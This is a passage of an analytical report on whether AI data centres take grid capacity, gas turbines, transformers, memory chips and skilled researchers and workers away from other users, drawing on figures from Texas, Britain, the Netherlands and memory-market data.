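Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, looked at projects without a signed contract that an executive of the local utility had vouched for in a letter. Of the demand due to start in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Data centres due between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. ERCOT multiplied the two rates, so its planners counted a 100 MW data centre as 27.6 MW. If the second rate already includes data centres that never opened, multiplying counts part of the shortfall twice, and the right figure could be closer to 50 MW.

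Most of the projects in the 474 GW are far less advanced than the ones Haesler studied, so it would be wrong to apply this rate to the whole amount. About 205 GW had the studies and models needed for Batch Zero at the end of July, and 27.6% of that is 57 GW. ERCOT's base load group is similar, at 65 GW, not counting another 25 GW that awaits a decision. In its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the state's grid, gives a much lower count of 15.9 GW of new demand with approved planning studies.

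Based on these figures, between 16 GW and 65 GW of the requests, or 3% to 14% of the total, seem real enough to plan for. The upper end may still be too high for 2030, because the IEA expects the average draw of all the world's data centres to grow by only 53 GW between 2025 and 2030, and Texas will not get all of it. But one utility, AEP Texas, has signed contracts for 41 GW by 2030 with customers, mostly data centres, that have put up money.

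Texas regulators have also had to choose a demand forecast. ERCOT's preliminary forecast, built from what utilities reported, had peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032. ERCOT (2026) acknowledges that few people in the industry found this credible. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state regulator two alternatives, a discount based on past completion rates or a forecast based on Batch Zero. In June the regulator chose the second and told ERCOT to use the base load group. This was sensible because past rates come from a period when projects were fewer and smaller, but it makes the forecast depend on how strictly ERCOT checks developers' documents.

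In Britain, the developers of 71 data centres told NESO they had taken a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits its money. These projects total about 20 GW, or 27% of the 73 GW. The developers had a reason to sound committed, because NESO manages the connection queue. NESO also reported that only 32% of data centre projects had a customer for their computers, though many of the others were waiting for a firm connection date before they could sign one.

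The queues greatly exaggerate AI's demand, but the part that is probably real is still large. Even 16 GW is almost a fifth of Texas's record demand.

### Homes and factories that have had to wait

West London is the clearest case of data centres displacing housing. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that developers in Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow might have to wait until as late as 2035 for new connections. Data centres had taken up much of the spare capacity there because their operators wanted to be near the fibre-optic cables that run along the M4 motorway. The network companies later let many smaller developments connect before the main upgrades were finished. They could do this partly because data centres fill up slowly and were not yet drawing all the power they had reserved.

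The Dutch figures for delayed homes are much larger, but data centres are not the main explanation. DutchNews' *Lack of electricity grid space threatens thousands of new homes* (2026) reports that Neprom, a developers' lobby group, warned that a freeze on new connections could threaten 200,000 homes in Utrecht, Gelderland and Flevoland. Another 62,000 are at risk in Eindhoven, where the local network company has not reserved capacity for housing. A further figure of 60,000 for Almere and Amsterdam overlaps with Neprom's total, because Almere is in Flevoland. Developers and local officials blamed a general lack of grid capacity and did not single out data centres. Data centres probably add to the shortage in Amsterdam, which has one of Europe's largest clusters of them, but removing them would not solve the shortage in Utrecht.

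The numbers also describe homes that may not get built rather than recorded delays. They came from groups that were asking MPs to give housing more of the grid.

Many warn that data centres delay grid connections for factories and charging sites, but few have measured it. Ofgem says the surge in demand, driven by data centres, risks delaying projects that matter for the economy and for cutting emissions, but it does not list any that have been delayed. Denmark's halt on new connections held up electric lorries, but Energinet's slow grid expansion contributed to the halt, as did the data centres in its queue. In Texas, about 47 GW of the 474 GW in the queue is for users other than data centres. Even without data centres, the queue would equal more than half the state's record demand.

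NESO or ERCOT could measure displacement directly by running its connection study twice, once with data centres and once without, and counting how many other projects would get an earlier date. PJM's market monitor made the equivalent comparison for capacity prices. The results would vary by substation. Without data centres, a factory in west London might connect years earlier, but there might be no change for a factory in a district where solar farms and heat pumps already fill every line.

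### Gas turbines and transformers

Developers who get a connection still need equipment, and so do the power companies that serve them. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Data centre developers were only some of the buyers. American utilities want turbines to replace old coal plants and meet growing demand, and countries in the Gulf and Asia want them for expanding cities and industry.

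The turbine shortage has already affected power plants meant for everyone. Energy Central reports that developers withdrew about 35% of the projects proposed to a Texas fund for new gas plants on the state's grid, citing turbine shortages as one reason. AI companies were bidding in the same market and could afford to pay more, though this does not show that they bought the missing turbines.

Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously, because many were left with idle factories when an American boom in gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s. GE Vernova plans to raise its output to about 24 GW a year by 2028, and Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it would double its capacity within two years. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants may supply data centres by 2030. Spread over five years, that is 3 to 5 GW a year, or roughly an eighth to a fifth of GE Vernova's planned output alone.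 On-site plants are therefore a minority of the turbine market, especially as some will use piston engines or fuel cells instead. AI's full share is larger, because utilities are also ordering turbines to serve data centres through the grid, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share.

Shortages of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, delay a wider range of projects, because every large power plant, wind farm, factory and housing district needs them. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order, with special steel and a lot of skilled handwork, so output grows slowly. In 2025 the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. It expected supply of large power transformers to fall 30% short of demand that year.

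Much of the demand for transformers predates the AI boom or is unrelated to it. Utilities are replacing decades-old transformers, and new solar and wind farms need many more of them than the few big plants they replace. Data centres have added to this existing shortage. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia but doesn't expect to open it until 2028, so until then hospitals and wind farms are competing with data centres for a roughly fixed supply.

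Power equipment differs from grid capacity because manufacturers can make more of it when prices are high, and a transformer works as well for a housing estate as for a data centre. If AI companies pay for extra factories and then need fewer transformers than they expected, other buyers will get theirs sooner and perhaps more cheaply. Until those factories open, the buyers with the least money will probably wait longest.

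### Why on-site gas needs so many turbines

A data centre with its own gas plant leaves more grid capacity for others but uses more power equipment. The IEA calculates that for reliable on-site supply, generating capacity must exceed the data centre's demand by 30% to 70%. Turbines break down and have to stop for maintenance, and a site without a grid connection cannot draw on other power plants in the meantime.

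Suppose a site needs 1 GW at all hours, and each turbine is out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others. With ten 100 MW turbines and no spares, the site would be short of power 40% of the time. With three spares, or 30% extra capacity, it would be short for about 27 hours a year. Larger turbines burn less fuel per MWh but need more spare capacity for similar reliability. With four 250 MW turbines, two spares, or 50% extra capacity, would cut the shortage to about 20 hours a year. Most data centre operators promise their customers far less downtime than that. They also need enough spare output or batteries to follow sudden swings in AI servers' demand.

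On a large grid, hundreds of power plants share the same spare capacity, and a reserve of 15% to 20% above peak demand is usually enough. A 1 GW data centre that leaves the grid can't draw on that reserve, so it may take 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines off the market, when 1.2 GW would have been enough on the grid.

The turbine shortage also reduces the speed advantage of generating power on site. About a fifth of the American on-site projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building. The agency doubts that on-site gas would get power to large numbers of data centres sooner, and finds that most operators would rather connect to the grid.

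### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

Since grids are built for the busiest hour, a data centre that avoids drawing power then might need few new plants or lines. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University tested this idea in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), using hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 American grid regions that cover about 95% of the country's peak. In each region, they treated the highest past demand in summer and in winter as the most the system could supply. They then added a constant new load and assumed it would cut its use whenever total demand exceeded that limit.

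They increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity that load could have used in a year. At 0.25%, the 22 regions could take 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of national peak demand. At 0.5% they could take 98 GW, and at 1%, 126 GW. At 0.25%, the new users would have to cut back during about 85 hours a year, for under two hours at a time on average. In most of those hours they could keep at least half their load running.

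This looks like a good deal for AI companies. The model 1 GW site described earlier costs $8.5 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of its output would waste about $21 million a year. A year's delay in connecting would cost far more, especially if the owner had already ordered the chips. In NESO's survey, 81% of British projects were open to a phased or flexible connection if it got them power sooner.

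The estimate is an upper limit because it leaves out several practical constraints. It assumes that electricity can reach every point in a region, but many data centres are waiting for a particular line or substation. It also assumes that every plant that met past peaks still exists and is available all season, although operators shut plants for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. Norris and colleagues present it as a first estimate of the room available on the grid, not a substitute for connection studies.

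Local grid limits can require far more hours without power than the Duke estimate. TenneT's flexible connections in the Netherlands allow for about 1,300 hours a year, fifteen times as many. The available capacity is also small compared with the connection queues. At 0.5% curtailment, Norris and colleagues found room for 10 GW in Texas, which is 2% of what developers have requested there, but more than half of the 16 GW with approved studies.

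Engineers have shown on a small scale that AI computers can follow such orders. In May 2025 the start-up Emerald AI ran a trial on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Its software sorted jobs by how much delay their owners would accept, then slowed or paused those that could wait longest. This cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours on a day of high demand, while the other jobs still received the promised service. Google had already reduced machine-learning power use at its Nebraska data centres during three grid events in 2024, and has since signed agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to do the same.

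The 256 chips in Phoenix draw only about 100 kilowatts, one ten-thousandth of a 1 GW site. A 25% cut is also too small for the Duke method in some hours, when the new load would have to drop by more than half. Batteries or backup generators could cover the difference, but diesel generators pollute, and air permits limit how long they can run. Companies' reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. When PJM suggested in 2025 that some new data centres should have to accept this kind of service, the large technology companies and their trade association objected, and PJM dropped the compulsory version.

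Large sites can also harm the grid by cutting their demand at the wrong moment, so their flexibility is useful only if the grid operator decides when they cut back. Many switch to their own batteries as soon as the voltage dips, and if several do so together, the grid suddenly has too much power. ERCOT identified four groups of large customers that could drop more than 3,200 MW this way once all their approved sites run at full capacity. In July the Texas regulator approved rules that require large computing sites to stay connected through such disturbances.

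Other users could also fill the quiet hours. Electric cars can charge at night, and some factories and heat pumps can shift part of their demand. In the Duke estimate, each additional block of demand has to accept more cuts than the one before, so if AI companies take the first 76 GW, later users will get a less reliable connection or have to pay for new supply.

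## Whether AI takes chips and memory from other buyers

Phone makers buy memory chips from the same factories as AI companies, and since late 2025 those factories have not been able to supply everyone. Other buyers' losses are easier to measure for memory chips than for grid connections, because research firms count how many phones manufacturers ship each quarter.

### From wafer to AI server

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with memory that feeds it data. Factories print both onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that they cut into chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, for phones as well as AI. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the memory.

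Every phone, laptop and server has DRAM, a fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash memory, also called NAND, is slower but keeps data without power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with far more data per second than ordinary DRAM could. TSMC and a few other companies mount the processor and several of these stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. AI servers also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM and flash.

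### Three gigabytes for one

A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. HBM chips are larger because they need extra connections, and one faulty layer can spoil a whole stack. Micron gave the ratio as three to one for DDR5, the current standard for computers, and said that it rises with each generation of HBM (*Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). By June 2026 it was saying "more than three times", according to S&P Global (2026). A Taiwanese press report summarised by TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, puts the ratio at four to one.

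Suppose the world's memory factories process 100 wafers a day, and each wafer yields either three units of ordinary memory or one unit of HBM.

| Wafers used for HBM | Ordinary memory | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 20 | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| 30 | 210 | 30 | 240 |

Increasing the wafers used for HBM from 20 a day to 30 adds ten units of HBM and cuts ordinary memory by 30 units, or 12.5%. To avoid that cut, the factories would have to process 110 wafers a day instead of 100.

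The industry is making roughly this move. A Samsung executive expects HBM to take nearly 30% of DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20%, according to *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026). The article adds that the squeeze on ordinary memory could be two or three times the change in HBM's share. That is an overstatement, because ordinary memory would still get 70 of every 100 wafers, down from 80. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory price service, estimates that HBM will use 22% of wafers at the end of 2026 but provide only about 9% of the year's memory. These figures imply a ratio of just under three, close to Micron's.

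The 400,000 chips in a 1 GW site would carry about 76 million GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), at roughly 190 GB each. The wafers needed to make it could instead produce 228 million GB of ordinary memory, enough for 38 million phones with 6 GB each.

### Who uses the rest of the memory

HBM explains only part of the shortage, because data centre operators also wanted much more ordinary memory. Factories get more memory out of each wafer as they improve their methods, and in March 2026 Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by just over 20% that year (*Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2026). On that forecast, the supply of ordinary memory would still have grown even as HBM expanded.

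DRAMeXchange estimates that HBM and standard server memory modules together make up 51% of the DRAM supplied in 2026. If HBM is 9% of the supply, server modules are about 42%. Measured in wafers, HBM uses about 22% of the industry's capacity, server modules about 36%, and phones, PCs, cars and everything else the remaining 42%.

Nobody knows how much of the 36% serves AI. Micron says AI agents are creating work for ordinary servers, but also that companies are replacing old ones. AI's share of wafers is therefore between 22%, counting only HBM, and 58%, counting all server memory. The share is growing by either measure. Servers will account for more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026).

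### What happened to prices

Micron's average DRAM price rose by about 20% in the quarter to November 2025 and by roughly 65% in the next, nearly doubling in six months. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM sales came to almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier. The amount of memory shipped had grown by only about 4%, so the average gigabyte cost about four and a half times as much.

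Price rises have since slowed. TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and by 15% to 20% for flash in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, listed in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, but at a level few phone makers would have thought possible in 2025. The IEA expects the shortage of HBM to last at least until the end of 2027.

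Memory makers are partly responsible for the shortage. IDC (2026), another market research firm, describes supply as "more controlled than constrained", because manufacturers remember earlier gluts and are deliberately adding capacity slowly. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said in October that the leading makers would supply 30% to 50% less DRAM for two or three quarters. A cut that large is hard to reconcile with the other figures, unless it refers only to the supply left for buyers without long contracts.

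Memory makers' profits also complicate the usual explanation that AI companies pay more. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's phone and PC business had an operating margin of 88% in the quarter to early September, against 76% for its cloud memory business, yet was the only division that shipped less memory. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports that HBM had become less profitable than some ordinary server modules, because makers sold it at prices fixed a year ahead while other prices soared.

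Moving wafers back to phone memory would have raised Micron's short-term margins, but the company had promised much of its output to customers who commit for years. By the end of September, it had already sold more than 75% of its 2027 production, according to 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点，物理AI将成下一个爆发点*. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) also forecasts that HBM contract prices could rise by 70% to 140% in 2027, which would make HBM more lucrative. Phone makers therefore cannot count on winning back supply by paying high prices.

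### Phones, computers, consoles and cars

Phone makers shipped 255.3 million smartphones in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). That was about 72 million, or 22%, fewer than a year earlier, and the steepest fall IDC has recorded. Two other research firms, Counterpoint and Omdia, both put the fall at 20% (Singh, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*; Semiconductor Today, *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*).

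All three firms link the fall to memory or to the higher prices it causes, though IDC notes that other components have also become more expensive. Counterpoint expects shipments to fall 13.9% over all of 2026 and another 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). In March, Micron had warned only of a decline in the low double digits.

Buyers of cheap phones have lost the most. In Omdia's figures, Apple's shipments held steady and Samsung's fell 5%, while Xiaomi's fell 29% and OPPO's 39%. Manufacturers are dropping models under $200 that no longer make money, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026), and many customers are keeping their old phones or buying refurbished ones. A family in a poor country that cannot afford its first smartphone loses much more than someone who replaces a good phone a year later than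 planned.

A rough calculation shows why the effects differ so much between products. The press report from December 2025 estimated that factories can make about 40 billion GB of DRAM a year. At that rate, sales of $200 billion in a quarter work out at around $20 per GB, compared with about $4.40 a year earlier. These figures indicate only the scale of prices, because they average many kinds of memory and large buyers negotiate their own prices.

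| Product | DRAM | Extra cost at these prices | Share of an assumed retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap phone | 4 GB | $62 | 41% of $150 |
| Average laptop | 16 GB | $250 | 36% of $700 |
| Average car | 16 GB | $250 | 0.8% of $30,000 |

Computer makers have responded by fitting smaller drives in ordinary models. They have also bought memory early, because TrendForce expects the supply for PCs to shrink in 2027. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X consoles use GDDR6, a type of graphics memory that manufacturers are phasing out, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). AI chips now drive most of the demand for its successor, GDDR7, so a console maker that redesigned a machine to use it would still have to compete with AI for memory.

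Carmakers can absorb higher chip prices, but they cannot sell a car with a part missing. In the 2021 chip shortage, they built several million fewer vehicles because they lacked parts that often cost only a few dollars. So far, the evidence from 2026 is mostly about higher prices. According to Micron's results, its revenue from cars, industrial machines and other embedded uses quadrupled from a year earlier to $4.6 billion in the quarter to May, and its gross margin on them rose from 26% to 79%. In the previous quarter, it had earned more from these customers while shipping them less memory. *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026) reports that older chips have also become more expensive, affecting networking gear and industrial devices.

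### Parts that only AI uses

Almost nobody except makers of AI chips and supercomputers wants HBM or the most advanced packaging. If Nvidia reserves a packaging line at TSMC, it mainly displaces rival designers of AI chips. AI demand affects buyers of phones and other products one step earlier in the supply chain, where those products need the same factories and materials as AI chips and their memory.

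| Part | Main users besides AI | Likely crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Supercomputers, some high-end processors | Small outside AI |
| Finished HBM | Supercomputers | Small outside AI |
| DRAM wafers | Phones, PCs, cars, ordinary servers | Large |
| Flash memory | The same | Large |
| TSMC's newest processor lines | High-end phones and PCs | Moderate, mostly for premium products |

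AI companies can also compete intensely with each other for memory. TrendForce (2026) expects HBM shipments to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027, which would still fall short of demand, and thinks some designers will put less memory in each chip. The large cloud companies also pay the higher prices. TrendForce estimates that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Expensive memory therefore slows data centre construction as well as phone sales, though these companies can raise far more money than a maker of $150 phones.

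### Computing for universities and hospitals

University researchers need AI chips too, but they have far fewer than the companies whose models they study. In Epoch AI's sample of AI supercomputers, companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In 2024 Princeton University set up a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 chips, which was large for a university. A 1 GW company site has more than a thousand times as many chips, and they are newer.

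Governments have built shared machines to narrow the gap. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. JUPITER in Germany, the largest machine in the European Union's public network, has about 24,000 chips, which AI researchers share with climate scientists and physicists. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers time on public supercomputers and computing credits donated by companies. In 2025, the Department of Energy announced a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia chips, a quarter as many as a 1 GW site has.

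Crowding out explains only part of the gap. Universities mainly lack money, and commercial sales funded the development of the chips they now use. If AI companies stopped buying, Nvidia would charge less for its existing chips but would have much less reason to design better ones. Still, research grants are fixed sums, so they buy less each time prices rise.

A shortage of AI chips affects hospitals only slightly, because a few chips, owned or rented, are enough to run a model that reads scans. The price of ordinary memory affects them more, because they run servers for patient records, imaging and laboratories. At the average prices above, a terabyte of DRAM for these servers costs about $20,000, up from $4,500 a year earlier.

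A small share of AI companies' chips would help researchers a lot. If a government asked each 1 GW site to set aside 1% of its chips for public research, each would provide 4,000 chips, almost as many as Isambard-AI has. Britain already ties priority for strategic data centres to computing for public services. A similar condition for research would give universities access without having to bid against AI companies, and would cost each site's owner about $85 million a year, based on Epoch AI's model.

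### New factories and the risk of a glut

High prices are paying for new factories, as supporters of equal treatment would expect. Micron first planned to invest $18 billion in its 2026 financial year, then raised the figure to $20 billion in December 2025 and to more than $25 billion in March 2026. It now expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year alone.

The new supply will arrive slowly. Micron expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in the middle of 2027, a second Idaho factory at the end of 2028, and output from New York in 2030 or later. DRAMeXchange does not expect substantial extra production before 2028. Micron's chief executive told investors in September that supply would be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and that he could see no end to the imbalance. He benefits if customers believe this, because it encourages them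 to sign long contracts, but the construction dates support his forecast at least for 2027.

Some customers are sharing the risk that demand for memory will fall. Micron has signed 26 agreements, some running to 2031, that oblige customers to pay for memory whether or not they take it. Customers have backed these agreements with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Ohio's tariff for data centres similarly requires minimum payments. The agreements protect Micron's investment, but a phone maker without billions to deposit may have to wait longer for memory.

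Memory makers have repeatedly built too much in good years and then had to sell at very low prices (Fortune, 2026). Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that this could happen again. The three-to-one ratio would make a glut worse. In the example with 100 wafers, if demand for HBM collapsed and the factories switched all 30 HBM wafers back to ordinary memory, the supply of ordinary memory would rise from 210 units to 300, or by 43%, before any new factory opened. Phones and laptops would become much cheaper. An estimate of AI's effect on other buyers should include these years of low prices, even though they would not undo the loss to people who went without a phone in 2026.

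### What ranking chip buyers would need

No government yet decides which of its own companies or public bodies should get chips first. Ranking chip buyers would be harder to enforce than ranking applicants for grid connections, because a substation serves one area under one regulator, while memory chips can be shipped by air and resold by a buyer who gets them at a favourable price. Most of the factories are in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and the United States, so a European government that ranked buyers would have little supply to distribute.

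Governments have influenced who gets chips before, with mixed results. During the 2021 shortage, the American, German and Japanese governments asked Taiwan to help their carmakers, and TSMC raised its output of an important type of car chip by about 60%. The request worked partly because cars needed only a small share of TSMC's capacity. Earlier, after the United States and Japan agreed in 1986 to stop Japanese companies selling memory too cheaply, Japan's trade ministry pressed the companies to produce less. Prices rose, and by 1988 American computer makers were short of memory.

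Governments also have legal powers to put some buyers ahead of others. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to fill certain orders first, and the armed forces use this power routinely. The European Chips Act allows the European Commission to impose priority orders in a declared crisis, mainly on factories that have received special status or public support, but Europe makes hardly any DRAM. American export rules already rank buyers by country. When the Commerce Department opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that American customers would not face shortages.

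A government that wanted to protect other buyers would also have to decide which ones to protect. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, and at 16 GB each they need less than 4% of the DRAM that factories can make. Reserving that amount, plus a little for medical equipment, would have little effect on AI companies. The United States could make this a condition of subsidies for memory factories, such as the roughly $6 billion it awarded Micron. But the roughly 1.1 billion phones made each year, with perhaps 8 GB each, need more than a fifth of the world's DRAM. Guaranteeing their supply would take a lot of memory away from data centres, including those that run AI for the same phones.

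## Whether AI takes researchers, engineers and building workers from other employers

An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, and an AI researcher spends about as long on a doctorate, but either can change employers within a month. Other employers can therefore lose staff to AI companies long before new people finish training. The AI industry's competition for workers has affected the researchers and engineers who design models very differently from the electricians, pipefitters and other building workers who put up data centres.

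### Where new AI researchers go

Companies hire most people who finish a doctorate in AI, but universities have recently been hiring more of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University, gives these figures for new graduates in the United States and Canada:

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
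| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Companies hired almost the same number of graduates in 2024 as in 2022, and most of the growth in hiring was at universities. Both now hire more than three times as many as in 2015, because there are far more graduates to hire. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. That is true of the number of researchers, but companies may still be taking the best ones. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that companies tended to hire the people whose work had the most impact. Some of the university jobs are also temporary research posts, and the people in them may join a company later.

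Few established professors had left for companies by 2025. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 109 North American departments reported on the staff they had lost that year. Of those staff, 39% retired, 38% moved to other universities and 7.5% went to industry. These figures exclude people who turned down a professorship to join a company. Of the departments that failed to fill a post, 46% said the main reason was rejected offers, while 21% said they could not find anyone qualified.

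Departures may have sped up since then. In July 2026, 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarised a report by The Information that named several professors who had joined Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply and expected most colleagues who had gone on leave to stay in industry. These few names don't show how large the change is, and the association has not yet published its figures for 2026.

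AI companies have also begun hiring from other fields. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors within about three months. Law360 Pulse's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* reports that dozens of lawyers left top firms for AI companies in 2026, often to do non-legal work.

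These numbers are tiny compared with the professions they come from. The loss could matter more in small fields, such as research on AI regulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. An economist who moves to an AI company to study job losses may get better data, but the employer has a stake in the findings.

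American academics have reasons other than AI to leave their universities. Associated Press' *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports that foreign universities are recruiting scientists who have lost research funding under the Trump administration. According to The Hechinger Report, nearly 70% of new doctorate holders across all subjects were already going into sectors outside academia.

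### The pay gap

The best measurements of pay stop in 2021, before the boom that followed ChatGPT. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to official records of their earnings. In 2001, someone at the threshold of the top 1% earned $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in a university. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, in 2015 prices. The gap had grown fivefold, while the gap among scientists in general grew by 75%.

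The typical pay gap between industry and universities was much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, male AI researchers typically earned $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women typically earned $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in universities. Over the 2010s and early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

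Public agencies have even more trouble hiring than universities. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and only nine of the 442 new doctoral graduates in 2024 took government jobs. An agency that inspects advanced AI models may need only a few dozen such people, but it has to compete for them with the companies it inspects.

### What universities lost

Researchers publish much less after they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people who moved between universities, since both groups were willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, the researchers in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers than expected from the comparison. They were also producing more than six times as many patents, but from a very low base, and their chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage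 points.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and compared those who joined one of six big technology companies with those who started on the path to a permanent university post. Five years later, the first group published 57% less. Across the whole field, this implies about 1,050 fewer AI papers a year and almost 2,000 fewer in other parts of computer science. By comparison, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 5,823 papers in 2025.

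The estimate is rough. Researchers who hope for a job at Google may publish more than usual in the years before they move, which would exaggerate the drop afterwards. People who joined the companies also produced more of the most influential AI papers, but fewer influential papers in other areas of computer science. Published research may therefore have lost more in subjects such as databases and security than in AI. Some of the unpublished work is still useful because it goes into products.

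Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether publishing a paper makes a researcher more likely to be hired by a company. They compared researchers whose papers were accepted at a conference with similar researchers whose papers were narrowly rejected, using the rejected papers and referees' scores that the conference releases. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the big companies by about three percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Companies therefore hire many people before a university can employ them as teachers.

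The most direct evidence on teaching is older and comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022), which identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Where departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary difference between universities), the number of students graduating four to six years later who founded AI start-ups was about 5% lower. Their companies raised 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less each on average.

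Start-ups in other kinds of information technology did not suffer, so a general decline at those universities is an unlikely explanation. The sample has only 504 founders, and students today can learn about AI from many more sources than they could in 2010. The study is evidence of modest harm to students, mostly from losing senior people.

### Software engineers are a different case

Other employers should find it easier to hire programmers who don't specialise in AI. AI wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added in September 2026, according to a securities filing described by Infobae (2026). The company therefore needs fewer people to write code than the same growth would once have required. Stanford HAI reports that employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, even as companies hire more AI specialists.

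Undergraduate enrolment in American computer science and information programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that the number of master's students had already fallen by a quarter in a year. Immigration policy probably explains part of that drop, because international students make up more than half of new admissions to many of these programmes.

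American universities awarded a record number of computer science doctorates in 2025, but new enrolments fell by 15%, the Computing Research Association found, so there will be fewer graduates in the early 2030s. That could cause a shortage of researchers, depending on how much research AI can do by then. A shortage of power engineers may be more pressing, because utilities need them to study grid connections. The number of bachelor's degrees in a group of hardware subjects that includes electrical engineering has fallen by 13% since 2020.

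### The workforce for one large site

A data centre needs between 0.7 and 2 construction workers per megawatt at the peak of building, according to a workforce study cited by Chmura, a labour market research firm. A 1 GW site would therefore need 700 to 2,000. Companies that put up many buildings at once can need far more. Meta, for example, expected 5,000 workers at its site in Louisiana. Electricians install the cables, switchgear and backup power, pipefitters build the cooling system, and linemen connect the site to the grid.

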